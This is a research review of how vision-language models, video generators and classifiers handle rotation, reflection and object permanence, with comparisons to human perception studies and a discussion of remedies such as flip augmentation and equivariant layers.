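A video generator has to produce many views of the same object, so its frames can contradict one another. *3DreamBooth* (2026) tests this with videos in which the camera fully circles an object. GPT-4o is given ten frames and four reference pictures and rates how well the object's shape is preserved, from 1 to 5. These ratings may be unreliable, since Niu and colleagues found that GPT-4o could not tell clockwise from anticlockwise quarter turns in photographs. However, the test also reconstructs the object's surface in 3D from the frames and compares it with real pictures.

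*OmniShowcase* (2026) used human judges instead. Forty-four people watched videos from five generators and chose the video in which the object best kept a consistent 3D shape as it turned. Across 24 sets of videos, they chose the paper's own generator most often. This ranks the generators, but even a winning video could have contained a deformed object.

A video can also seem consistent because it never shows the difficult side of the object. When *OmniShowcase* reconstructed objects from the videos, those from the other generators were only thin shells, because their videos covered only part of the surface. A fair test has to check that the object makes the full turn.

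*CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) measures shape changes more directly. It reconstructs a 3D surface from each frame and compares it with the surface from the first frame, using the distance from points on one surface to the nearest points on the other. The rendered test scenes show objects falling, colliding or rolling behind something. Objects, colours and surroundings vary within each kind of event, and the falls and collisions are shown from several viewpoints.

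The quality of the videos varied considerably with the scene and viewpoint. A generator that followed the objects' 3D form and motion should not do much worse just because the camera has moved. Larger models were not always more consistent, and generators did better when they received the start of a video rather than a single picture. But these results combine shape with other measures, such as motion and background stability, so they don't show how much the objects themselves changed. The shape measure also has a weakness, because the reconstruction has to fill in the hidden side of the object in every frame and can fill it in differently each time.

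### Objects that pass out of sight

When an object passes behind something, the generator has to preserve the object's form without being able to copy it from the previous frame. *MemoBench* (2026) tested ten generators using 360 real or simulated reference videos in which objects disappear and come back, and found that none reliably preserved the objects' form.

Ordinary measures of smooth motion can miss this failure. *GeCo* (2025) collected 30 clips in which something covers part of the scene, then uncovers it to reveal a different object. A measure based on how pixels move between frames almost completely failed to locate the change, because the new object has no matching pixels in the earlier frames. A measure that compared the depth of the scene located it well. *Orbia* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to whole places. The camera explores a scene and returns, which makes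 it possible to check whether things the generator invented along the way are still there.

*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 video models on 300 short scenes. In some scenes, objects roll through a tunnel or sit behind a moving screen, and in others they meet solid barriers or collide. Each model received the first half of a video and a description, and 20 people judged pairs of results without knowing which models had made them.

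Two commercial models, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, tied for first place, each winning 77.9% of its comparisons, with a tie counted as half a win. A win means only that the judges preferred one video to the other, and they also considered how natural the motion looked and how well the video matched the description. The win rate therefore doesn't measure how often either model kept the objects intact.

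In one scene, three coloured balls roll into a tunnel in separate lanes. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 added a fourth ball and did not keep the original lanes. This may be partly because the model repaints the frames it receives and is not designed to show what happens after they end.

Another scene has three identical cups on a turntable, with a ball under the front one. After half a turn, that cup should be at the back. Seedance 2.5 drew the rotation correctly but then showed the front cup being lifted. It could draw the rotation without tracking which cup had moved where.

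Zhang and colleagues also trained their own model on 1.5 million videos of such scenes. The model came third overall and first on scenes where a screen temporarily hides still objects, but only eighth on collisions. Its training videos came from the same 150 scene-making programs as the test, but differed in colours, lighting and other details. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether the model learned the general rule that hidden objects keep their form or only how these kinds of scene usually continue.

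## Shown one example of a transformation, do models infer the rule?

Most of the tests so far name the transformation. An analogy test instead shows an object before and after a change, and the model must infer the change and apply it to another object. GPT-4V, a leading VLM of 2023, almost always detected that an object had rotated, but was barely better than chance at recognising how a new object would look after the same rotation. Newer models solve much harder puzzles of this kind, though usually from grids of numbers rather than pictures.

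A single example can fit several rules. If an arrow that points right becomes an arrow that points left, the change could be a reflection or a half turn, because the arrow's top and bottom halves mirror each other. A shoe seen from the side would distinguish the two, since a half turn would leave its sole facing up. The arrow also fits rules that involve neither transformation, such as "make it point left", which gives the wrong answer when the next object already points left.

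### What changed, how it changed, and what comes next

Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024), in *KIVA*, adapted analogy tests from child psychology. They made 4,300 before-and-after pairs from 3D models of household objects and toys. In each pair, an object changes in colour, size or number, or is rotated or reflected. The subject first picks the kind of change from four answers. A subject who gets this right then picks the exact change, such as a quarter turn or a half turn, from three answers. Finally, every subject sees a new object and picks which of three pictures shows it after the same change. Leaving aside an extra option, "Doesn't apply", guessing would be right 25% of the time on the first question and 33% on each of the other two.

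The scores below cover the basic version of the test, with 40 adults and 20 children aged 3 to 7.

| | Rotation: what | Rotation: how | Rotation: new object | Reflection: what | Reflection: how | Reflection: new object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 97.5% | 95.0% | 92.4% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Children | 80.5% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4V | 99.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% | 95.3% | 58.3% | 34.7% |
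| Guessing | 25% | 33% | 33% | 25% | 33% | 33% |

GPT-4V was better than the children at noticing what kind of change had happened. For rotation, it described the change about as well as they did but was worse at applying it to a new object. We can estimate how often each described the rotation completely by multiplying the "what" and "how" scores, which gives 60% for GPT-4V and 61% for the children. But the children picked the right picture for the new object 63% of the time, and GPT-4V only 36%. The standard errors of the children's scores, 6 to 8 points, are too small to explain that gap.

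GPT-4V picked the right picture for 73.5% of colour changes in the same format, so it did not simply misunderstand the final question. On a sample of trials, Yiu and colleagues gave models the correct description of the change before asking about the new object. This did not help much with number, rotation or reflection, so working out the rule was not the only difficulty. A model also has to see which of three pictures shows the right turn, and GPT-4V may have failed at that.

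A later version of the study added o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, which was the strongest model tested. It too did better with colour and size than with number, rotation and reflection, and Yiu and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested matched a three-year-old on number or reflection. When o1 received the parts of the puzzle as separate images instead of one combined picture, it improved on colour, size and number but not on rotation or reflection, so crowded pictures don't seem to explain the results on those two.

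For every kind of change, o1 was more likely to pick the right picture when it had described the change correctly. We would expect this from a model that applies the rule it has stated. It could also happen if some objects are easier to see clearly, since that would help with both questions.

A harder version, KiVA-adults, also changes the new object's starting state, which rules out shortcuts like "make it point left". It adds turns of 45 and 135 degrees. Adults picked the right picture for 88.8% of rotations and 84.2% of reflections, while GPT-4V scored 37.6% and 37.1%. One of the three kinds of reflection in this version flips the object along both axes, which is the same as a half turn, so it doesn't test mirror reversal.

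### A small network that solved KiVA

By October 2025, a far smaller model could solve nearly all of these puzzles. *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge* (jsalvasoler, 2025) describes the model, which placed second in a competition based on KiVA. It solved every test puzzle at the two easier levels and 95% at the hardest, where two features of the new object differ from the example, for an overall score of 95.9%.

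The network is a vision transformer with 22.7 million parameters. It encodes the "before" and "after" pictures together as one vector that represents the change. It does the same for the new object paired with each of the three possible results, then picks the pair whose vector is most similar to the example's. Encoding each picture separately and subtracting the two vectors worked less well. Encoding them together lets attention compare a patch in one picture directly with patches in the other, which probably helps when an object has turned and its parts have moved.

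This result shows that the pictures contain enough information and that a small vision transformer can learn to use it, for rotations and reflections as well as colours. It is much weaker evidence that the network can infer a rule from one example. The network trained on about 1.3 million puzzles (20 rounds of 65,536), and the benchmark's own code generated about 96% of them. It had therefore seen the same kinds of change many times before the test, and only had to recognise which one had occurred in each puzzle. A better test of inference would use a change missing from training, such as a slant.

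### Right answers from unintended rules

A model choosing among three pictures can also be right by luck. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, largely avoids this problem. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to produce the result for a new grid with every cell correct. The grids can be up to 30 cells wide and high, with ten colours, so random guessing almost never works.

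A correct grid doesn't show how the solver found it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues therefore asked models for both the grid and the rule in words. They used ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC with 480 puzzles about 16 concepts, such as inside and outside or horizontal and vertical. None of the concepts is specifically about rotation or reflection, so the results are only indirect evidence about those transformations.

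The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three groups. An intended rule is the one the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule also fits all the examples but relies on some other pattern, and an incorrect rule does not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. The text version of the puzzle uses the digits 0 to 9 only as names for colours, so their order should not matter. Gemini's rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong answer for the new grid.

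The table shows results for people and for three models with access to Python. The middle two columns give percentages of the correct grids, and the last column gives percentages of the wrong grids.

| | Correct grids | Correct grid, unintended rule | Correct grid, incorrect rule | Wrong grid, intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
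| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 29.6% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 20.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| People, images | 73% | 3.9% | 5.0% | – |

The figures for people's rules leave out the 19% of correct answers whose rules the researchers could not classify, and they did not collect rules for people's wrong answers.

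When given the puzzles as text, o3 solved slightly more of them than people did, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 9% for people. An unintended rule fits the examples but may not work on the new grid. We can calculate from these figures that o3's grid was correct 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule for a text puzzle, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures were almost the same, at 95% and 54%. Some of the difference may arise because models use unintended rules more often on harder puzzles, but it is also what we would expect if those rules are less general.

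In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 ignored the shapes' orientation and based its answer on whether a certain colour was already present. Apparently only two results were plausible, a line along the top or a line down the right side, so even a poor rule like this will be right about half the time. Among rules that fitted the examples, 45% were unintended for the horizontal and vertical concept, compared with an average of 30% across all concepts.

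The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because people saw pictures while the models read digits. People given the puzzles as tables of numbers might also notice that the larger number always wins. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. The results with images are a partial check. Without Python, o3 gave an unintended rule for only 4 of its 59 correct grids, counting both levels of reasoning effort. With Python, it did so for 37 of 227. Python may have encouraged such rules by letting o3 turn the picture back into numbers. But it also let o3 solve more puzzles, and o3 may have been more likely to give unintended rules for the additional ones.

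### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

A model could find a grid in one way and describe it in another, so the researchers checked whether each stated rule matched the grid that came with it. It did in 92% to 98% of the cases they could judge, which rules out that the models were reciting plausible rules unrelated to their answers. The match doesn't establish that the models used the rules to produce the grids. They reasoned before giving either one, so a model could have worked out the grid first and then written a rule to fit.

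Mistakes are better evidence here than correct grids with intended rules, which can't settle the question because every successful method produces the same grid. Of o3's wrong text grids, 52.1% came with an unintended rule, and its grids nearly always matched its stated rules. If o3 had used the intended rule and made an error writing out the numbers, the grid would rarely match another rule exactly. This partly meets the standard that a stated rule should predict a model's mistakes, but each rule had to account for only one new grid, and o3 wrote the rule and the grid at the same time.

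The models' rules also varied between runs of the same puzzle. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the text puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of them. The human raters may have added to this variation, since pairs of them agreed on only 85% of rules in a separate check. Even so, a model's stated rule is better evidence about that attempt than about a general procedure it would use again.

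Researchers can also test whether a model has inferred the rule, without relying on the model's description of it, by changing something that shouldn't matter. If they rename the colours in a puzzle, the correct answer stays the same except for the new names. A solver f should therefore be equivariant, meaning that f(σx) = σf(x), where x is the puzzle and σ is the renaming. A solver that treats colour codes as quantities, for example by relying on 8 being greater than 3, will not satisfy this equation.

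In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "~" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. They used the public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the original corpus, and ARC-AGI-2, its harder successor. The results are averages of two runs.

| | Digits | Symbols | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 79.0% | 65.2% | 82% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23.0% | 15.1% | 66% |

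Beger and colleagues think the drop shows that training on ARC puzzles had overfitted the model to the usual digits. The symbols may also be harder for a language model to read in rows, whatever rule it uses. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because it would change only what each digit means. GPT-5.2 kept most of its score, so shortcuts based on the digits can't explain most of its success.

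### The rise in ARC scores

The best evidence that models can infer rules comes from the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning score in the 2025 competition, which 1,455 teams entered, was 24%. It also cites a study in which people could solve every puzzle without training. Reported scores for commercial models rose from 3.0% for o3 in May 2025 to 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

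ARC puzzles draw on basic geometry along with counting, objects and other ideas, so an overall score doesn't show how well a model handles rotation and reflection. But a score this high makes a general failure at them unlikely. If a fifth of the puzzles required a rotation or a reflection, and all of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors fell on those puzzles, it would still have solved 62.5% of them.

Shortcuts are also unlikely to explain the whole rise. If GPT-5.6 Sol lost the same share of its score as GPT-5.2 did when symbols replaced the digits, it would still reach about 61%. This estimate is rough, since the two models may have learned to solve the puzzles in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol may also use unintended rules as often as o3 did, which a grid score wouldn't reveal because it doesn't measure which rule a model used.

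### Numbers instead of pictures

Beger and colleagues point out that nearly all ARC evaluations, including those in the ARC Prize competitions, give the grids as text. This makes rotation and reflection much easier to carry out. Mirroring a grid with the rows 1 2 3 and 4 5 6 only reverses each row, giving 3 2 1 and 6 5 4. A quarter turn anticlockwise gives the rows 3 6, 2 5 and 1 4. If the original grid is W columns wide, the value in row r, column c of the turned grid comes from row c, column W − 1 − r of the original, counting from 0.

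A model can carry out these steps using only the numbers, without finding an object's edges or judging an angle. It can also check a proposed rule against every cell of the examples before it answers. Success on such puzzles is therefore good evidence that a model can infer and apply a geometric rule when it is given the value of every cell, but not that it can recognise a rotated shoe in a photograph.

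The 2025 models were much less accurate with images than with text. At the same reasoning effort and without Python, o3's accuracy on ConceptARC fell from 77.1% with text to 5.6% with images, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 66.0% to 4.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 60.2% to 5.2%. Python raised o3's accuracy with images to 29.2%, probably because the model could use image-processing software to read the grid.

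Many of the errors with images came from misreading the grid. Even when the models could use Python, Beger and colleagues found signs of this in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. The models got the size of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Every cell has to be right, so even one small error makes the answer wrong. If a model read each cell of a 10 by 10 grid correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would read the whole grid correctly only 13% of the time. The models also had to write their answers as digits, while people filled in a coloured grid with an editing tool.

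For this reason, grid accuracy understates how often the models found the rule. With images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. As with the pixel-level scores of image editors, a wrong output does not prove that the model inferred the wrong transformation.

But all three models also stated the intended rule less often with images than with text. With text, o3 and Claude each stated it for about 57% of the puzzles, and Gemini for 46%. This is not surprising, since a model that misreads the examples will look for a rule that fits the wrong change.

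GPT-4V only had to choose a picture on KiVA, so trouble with writing out a grid can't explain its results there. It could have misjudged the orientation of the objects or failed to apply the change to a new one, and the test does not separate these errors. GPT-5.5's results on the card rotations test show that newer models have at least some of the ability GPT-4V lacked, but that test names the transformations in advance, so the model did not have to infer them. Giving current models the same ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as text and as pictures, without Python, and asking them to state the rule in words would show how much of their success with numbers carries over to pictures.

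## Do people make the same mistakes?

A failure is evidence that a model lacks a geometric rule only if something that has the rule would not fail in the same way. People are the obvious comparison, and they also have trouble with reversal and rotation. Young children write letters backwards, and adults take longer to match two views of an object when the views are further apart. If models had only these difficulties, their low scores would be weak evidence that they lack the rule.

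### Mirror errors in children, adults and monkeys

Babies treat an image and its mirror image alike from the age of 3 or 4 months, according to *Written Language Acquisition Is Both Shaped by and Has an Impact*, and children can keep confusing "b" with "d" for two or three years after they start to read. Dehaene, Nakamura and colleagues (2009), in *Why do children make mirror errors in reading?*, describe a test by Cornell in which children wrote their names next to the right-hand margin of a page. Nearly all the 5- and 6-year-olds wrote from right to left, and the habit had disappeared by age 8.

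Children produce mirror writing without being taught it, and Dehaene and colleagues propose that it comes from a tolerance for reversal that people share with other primates. The tolerance is usually helpful, since a predator is equally dangerous whichever way it faces. Reading is an exception, so on this account children have to unlearn the tolerance for letters. Dehaene and colleagues call the idea "admittedly speculative", but an experiment with French and Japanese adults supports part of it. Participants saw a drawing or a word, then a second one, and judged whether the object the second one showed or named was larger in real life than a computer screen. They answered 93 milliseconds faster if they had just seen the same drawing, and 66 milliseconds faster if they had seen it mirrored. For words, mirroring reduced the gain from 85 to 25 milliseconds, and mirrored French words produced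 no reliable gain. Brain scans showed the same contrast between drawings and words within the visual word form area, a small region that specialises in reading.

Researchers can separate the effect of reading from that of age by testing adults who never learned to read. Pegado, Nakamura and colleagues (2013), in *Literacy Breaks Mirror Invariance for Visual Stimuli*, showed people two items in quick succession and told them to answer "same" even if the second was a mirror image of the first. The table, calculated from their results, shows how much longer people took on mirrored pairs than on identical ones.

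| | Pictures | Invented letters | Letter strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to read as children | 23% | 46% | 65% |
| Learned to read as adults | 21% | 27% | 31% |
| Never learned to read | no reliable difference | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

Only ten people in the study could not read, and they were slower and less accurate overall, so a small effect might have gone unnoticed. But other studies support the same conclusion. *A cultural side effect* reports that adults who cannot read are far worse at telling mirror images of shapes and objects apart than people who learned to read in adulthood. Learning to read therefore seems to make people better at detecting reversal and less able to ignore it.

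Monkeys show a similar tolerance even though they don't read. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* describes recordings by Rollenhagen and Olson from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, an area that helps identify objects. Some cells responded more similarly to left-right mirror images than to up-down ones, even when the images appeared in different places. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* reports that only a small proportion of the area's cells behave this way, so the brain as a whole could still register which way an object faces.

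### Why image classifiers develop the same confusion

Convolutional networks also come to treat left-right mirror images as more alike than up-down ones. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, compared a network's internal responses to pairs of mirror images and calculated

mirror confusion = (d_ud − d_lr) / (d_ud + d_lr),

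where d_ud is the distance between the responses to an up-down pair and d_lr the distance for a left-right pair. Distances of 6 and 4, for example, give 0.2. In VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the value rose through the layers. It did not in a copy with random weights, so the confusion comes from training and not from the design alone.

In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) trained two similar networks on photographs of house numbers, half of them mirrored. They trained one to label a mirrored 7 as a 7 and the other to put it in a separate category. The first network learned to respond alike to mirrored views of faces, which were not in its training data, while the second showed little of this. Both networks had seen the same pictures, so the difference came from whether the labels required them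 to ignore reversal.

Photographs of animals and vehicles had the same effect without any mirrored copies, because the left and right halves of these objects match. Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the result in two steps. Training first makes the network's maps f roughly equivariant to reflection M, so a mirrored picture produces mirrored maps. A later layer h then combines values from across each map and largely ignores where they came from. If both steps were exact, then

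h(f(Mx)) = h(Mf(x)) = h(f(x)),

and the network would lose the direction altogether. The layer where this happens was also the one that best matched recordings from a face area in macaques whose cells respond alike to left and right profiles.

A flip should not change the label of a photograph, so mirror confusion in a classifier is poor evidence that it lacks a rule it could otherwise have used. This reasoning doesn't apply to a VLM's mistakes on left-right questions, where a flip does change the correct answer. The mechanism may also not apply to the encoders of most VLMs, since the vision transformer that Farzmahdi and colleagues tested did not develop this response to mirrored views.

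### Why people take longer when the angle is larger

People seem to process reflection and rotation partly separately. *Interpreting the orientation of objects* describes patients with brain damage who can no longer tell mirror images apart but can still judge other differences in orientation, and patients with the opposite problem.

In a classic 1971 experiment, Shepard and Metzler gave people a mental rotation task with pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes. Accuracy was high, and the average response time grew in proportion to the angle between the two views, as Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*. Shepard and Metzler estimated that people mentally rotated the objects at 60 degrees per second. Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning it within the plane of the picture.

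We would expect response time to increase steadily with the angle if people turned one object in their mind, through the angles in between, until it lined up with the other. If they instead compared descriptions that were the same from every angle, the angle should not affect their response time. The result for depth suggests that they turned a three-dimensional object rather than a flat drawing. In a later experiment, Cooper asked people to imagine a shape rotating and then showed them a test shape partway through. They responded quickly if it appeared at the angle the imagined shape should have reached, and more slowly the further it was from that angle.

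A straight line through average times doesn't prove that the movement is continuous, since a series of small jumps would produce the same line. Khazoum and colleagues looked for jumps by putting people in virtual reality and, in some trials, letting them turn one of the objects with a thumbstick. The object disappeared while it turned, so participants couldn't watch for a match. After four of the 19 participants were excluded, the remaining 15 made only 1.05 turns per trial on average, each of about 73 degrees. They usually stopped within 45 degrees of the other object and then answered. This suggests that they used large jumps and rough alignment, at least when they could turn the object by hand.

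### A network that turns objects to compare them

Khazoum and colleagues built a network that works in a similar way. Its first part converts each picture into a three-dimensional grid of features that can be rotated like the object. The second part describes each object as a list of the nine steps from one cube to the next, using the directions up, down, left, right, forward and back. The third part compares the two lists, then either outputs "same" or "mirror", or selects a quarter or half turn. If it selects a turn, the network rotates one grid and compares again.

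The lists show how reflection differs from rotation. When read from the same end, a path that goes up, right and forward becomes up, left and forward in a mirror. After a half turn about the vertical axis, it becomes up, left and back.

On objects it had not seen in training, the network was right 96.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for people who could not turn the objects and 95.3% for those who could. It averaged 0 turns when the views were at the same angle, 0.71 when they were 60 degrees apart, and 1.03 at both 120 and 180 degrees. If each turn takes a fixed time, these averages reproduce the rise in people's response times up to 120 degrees but not the further rise to 180. The network's errors did not fall on the same trials as people's, although people agreed only weakly with one another.

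Ordinary image networks trained directly to answer "same" or "mirror" did almost perfectly on the training objects but only about as well as guessing on new ones, except when the rotation stayed within the picture plane. They had apparently learned the particular objects but not how to compare objects in general. Khazoum and colleagues' network avoided this partly because they gave it much of the solution, including 201,600 training examples with correct lists of steps. All its objects consisted of ten cubes seen from a fixed height, so there is no evidence that it could compare everyday objects such as shoes.

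Another version of the network compared the two lists without turning anything and scored 97.0%. This shows that a system can solve the task without the step-by-step process people use, so a model could have the rule even if its accuracy or speed doesn't depend on the angle.

### People and models on the same items

*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) tested people and VLMs on the same pairs of letters, turned by different amounts. The task was to say whether the second letter was a rotated copy or a mirror image of the first. People scored 79.6% and four VLMs averaged 56.7%, where guessing would get 50%. People answered under time pressure, which may have lowered their score. If the test used the ordinary alphabet, some items had no right answer, because letters such as "O" look the same in a mirror.

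Both people and models made more errors at larger angles, and the models did worst at the angles where people took longest. For angles up to 90 degrees, the correlation between model accuracy and human response time was −0.88. This is weaker evidence of a shared difficulty than its size suggests, because it compares averages for only ten angles. Anything that makes large turns harder for a model, such as a shortage of rotated letters in its training data, would produce the same correlation even if the model did nothing similar to what people do.

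The size of the drop also differs. On a harder sample with turns of 90 to 270 degrees, people scored 75.2%, while the models fell to 47.8%, no better than guessing. People seem to have a method that works at these angles but sometimes goes wrong, whereas the models show no sign of having one.

Gemini 1.5 Pro made a kind of error that people mostly did not. *Decoupling the Components of Geometric Understanding in Vision Language Models* (Kosoy, Dahmani and colleagues, 2025) tested the model and 15 American adults on finding the odd one out in sets of six figures. The odd one differed in handedness in some sets and in distance in others. When all six figures had the same orientation, so that comparing them required no rotation, people did about equally well at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Gemini nearly matched them at 90 degrees but did worse at 0 and 45, and worst when each figure had a different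 orientation.

A lack of formal geometry lessons doesn't produce such low scores in people. In an earlier study, adults of the Munduruku, an Amazonian people, scored about 60% on the sets with mixed orientations, where guessing would get 16.7%. The comparison with Gemini is less clear-cut because the test has no defined answers, and any of the six figures could be the odd one out for some reason. But if Gemini were choosing by some other criterion, its choices should not depend on the angle that all six figures share.

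### Does extra time help models as it helps people?

People recognized objects in unusual poses almost perfectly when they had unlimited viewing time. When Ollikka and colleagues limited that time, people's accuracy fell to about the level of the vision networks, though people and networks still differed in which images they got wrong. People apparently use the extra time for some further process that the networks lack.

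A VLM can spend extra time by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Budny and colleagues compared models' direct answers with their answers when prompted to reason. They also tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which are trained to reason at length.

| | People | Direct answer | Prompt asks for reasoning | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the odd geometric figure | 78.2% | 66.9% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
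| Count separate shapes in different colours | 98.5% | 91.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Count overlapping shapes of one colour | 69.9% | 43.9% | 41.3% | 43.9% |
| Rotated letter or mirror image | 79.6% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 58.1% |

Reasoning helped most where the parts of the picture can be told apart in words. A model can count "the red one, the blue one, the green one", but it has no such labels for a pile of identical shapes or for the stages of a turning letter. Budny and colleagues conclude that VLMs can work step by step in words but not on the image itself. The last column also reflects other differences between the models, so its gains may not all come from longer reasoning.

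Giving o3 tools that crop and rotate images made a much larger difference. It scored 88.8% on the harder letter pairs, above people's 75.2%, while the three reasoning models without tools averaged 48.4%. Budny and colleagues take this as evidence that the models fail because they lack step-by-step visual processing. But the result could be explained equally well by the software rotating the images exactly, which left o3 only to choose the angle and compare two aligned letters. The tools did not help with overlapping shapes, which cropping and rotating cannot separate.

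A closer test would give one model different amounts of reasoning on unfamiliar shapes and record how much it used at each angle. If the model turned the shapes step by step, it should need more reasoning for larger angles, much as Shepard and Metzler's participants needed more time. GPT-5.5 solved half of the card rotation items without tools, which shows that image software is no longer essential for this kind of task. It doesn't show whether the model turned the shapes or compared descriptions of them.

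## Which remedies work, and do they teach the rule?

The most direct remedy for a network that fails on rotated or mirrored pictures is to train it on such pictures. In this method, called augmentation, a program randomly flips or rotates training pictures and keeps their labels. Other remedies build the symmetry into the network's layers, or let a VLM draw pictures or run code before it answers. The remedies differ in how far their gains carry over to objects and angles missing from training.

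### Training on flipped and turned copies

Augmentation takes little extra compute and often works well. In Gunasekar's experiments on CIFAR-10, random flips and crops of up to 4 pixels raised a convolutional network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 90.9% to 96.1%.

Training can also do more for stability than changing the design. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured how far the outputs of 410 classifiers departed from exact equivariance. Blurring before subsampling reduced this error, but larger models, more data and modern training methods reduced it much more. The classifiers still hadn't learned an exact rule, because they were less equivariant on test pictures than on training pictures, and the gap grew for pictures unlike the training data.

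Flip augmentation also assumes that a mirrored photograph is as natural as the original. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Chirality*, write this as

D(x) = D(Tx),

where D(x) is how likely the picture x is to occur and T is the flip. This differs from asking whether an object has handedness. A hand does, but left and right hands appear in photographs about equally often, so a mirrored hand looks normal. A toy horse has no handedness, but if people only photographed toy horses facing left, a mirrored one would stand out.

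If the assumption held, no network could tell flipped photographs from unflipped ones more than half the time. Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell them apart using photographs of people from Instagram, then tested it on new Instagram photographs and on more varied ones from Flickr.

| | Instagram | Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs, resized | 92% | 57% |
| Random crops | 80% | 59% |
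| Random crops, trained without visible text | 74% | 55% |

The assumption is therefore false, partly because image processing can leave traces that reveal a flip, whatever the scene shows. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks starting from its left edge, so any incomplete block falls on the right. A flip moves that block to the left, where a network can detect it. Lin and colleagues show that a processing step J cannot introduce such traces if flipping a picture x before the step gives the same result as flipping it afterwards, or J(Tx) = T(Jx), where T is the flip. JPEG compression combined with the step that fills in colours from a camera's sensor fails this condition. Networks could detect flips in random noise that had been through both steps, even with random cropping.

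The other cues come from people's habits. Text was the strongest cue, but the network also responded to watches, which people usually wear on the left wrist, and to shirt collars, which usually button on the same side. On a collection of portraits, a similar network detected flips 81% of the time. Lin and colleagues found that visible hair partings in the portraits ran in one direction about twice as often as in the other, and that over two thirds of the people looked towards the left. On another collection of faces, accuracy fell to 60%.

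A network can therefore detect mirrored photographs without a general grasp of reflection, since none of these cues would help it with an unfamiliar shape. The false assumption probably does little harm when the task is to name objects, because "watch" is the correct label whichever wrist the watch is on, but it matters more when the task is to say which side something is on.

### When the flip makes the caption false

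Suppose a photograph x shows a cup to the left of a plate, and its caption says so. If a program flips half of the training pictures but leaves their captions unchanged, x can reach the model in two ways. It can be an original photograph with the caption "left", or a flipped copy of the mirror image Mx, whose caption says "right". The share of "left" captions among the copies of x is then

D(x) / (D(x) + D(Mx)).

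If the photograph and its mirror image are equally common, this is one half, so the captions give the model no information about the side, and more training of the same kind can't help.

The calculation changes when there is a shop sign in the background, because backwards lettering is rare, so D(Mx) is close to zero. The model can then learn to detect flipped copies by their lettering and give them the original photograph's caption. It would answer correctly for ordinary photographs and wrongly for mirrored ones, so it would fail every pair in a paired flip test.

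This calculation shows what the training rewards, but it doesn't measure how much flips have harmed any actual VLM. Web captions rarely mention left and right in the first place. Flips also don't necessarily remove handedness from the vision encoder, since DINOv3 was trained with flips and its layers still kept much of it.

The remedy is to swap "left" and "right" in the caption whenever the picture is flipped, which is the equivariant behaviour the question requires. The swap also applies to sides of the body, because a man raising his left hand appears to raise his right in the mirror image. A program that makes the swap must leave phrases like "one slice left" unchanged. For a quarter turn, it would have to change "above" to "left of" or "right of", depending on the direction of the turn. With corrected captions, each photograph and its mirror image form a flip pair, so a model gains nothing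 by always answering "left".

### Building reflection into a layer

Equivariant networks don't have to learn from examples what a flip does, because their layers respond to it in a fixed way. The simplest design applies every filter together with its mirror image. For example, a filter with weights (3, 1) applied to a two-pixel patch with values (5, 2) outputs 3 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 17.

| | Patch (5, 2) | Mirrored patch (2, 5) |
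|---|---|---|
| Filter (3, 1) | 17 | 11 |
| Mirrored filter (1, 3) | 11 | 17 |
| Sum of the two outputs | 28 | 28 |
| Difference | 6 | −6 |

For any patch and filter, mirroring the patch swaps the two outputs, so their sum stays the same and their difference changes sign. A classifier needs the sum, while the difference records which way round the patch is.

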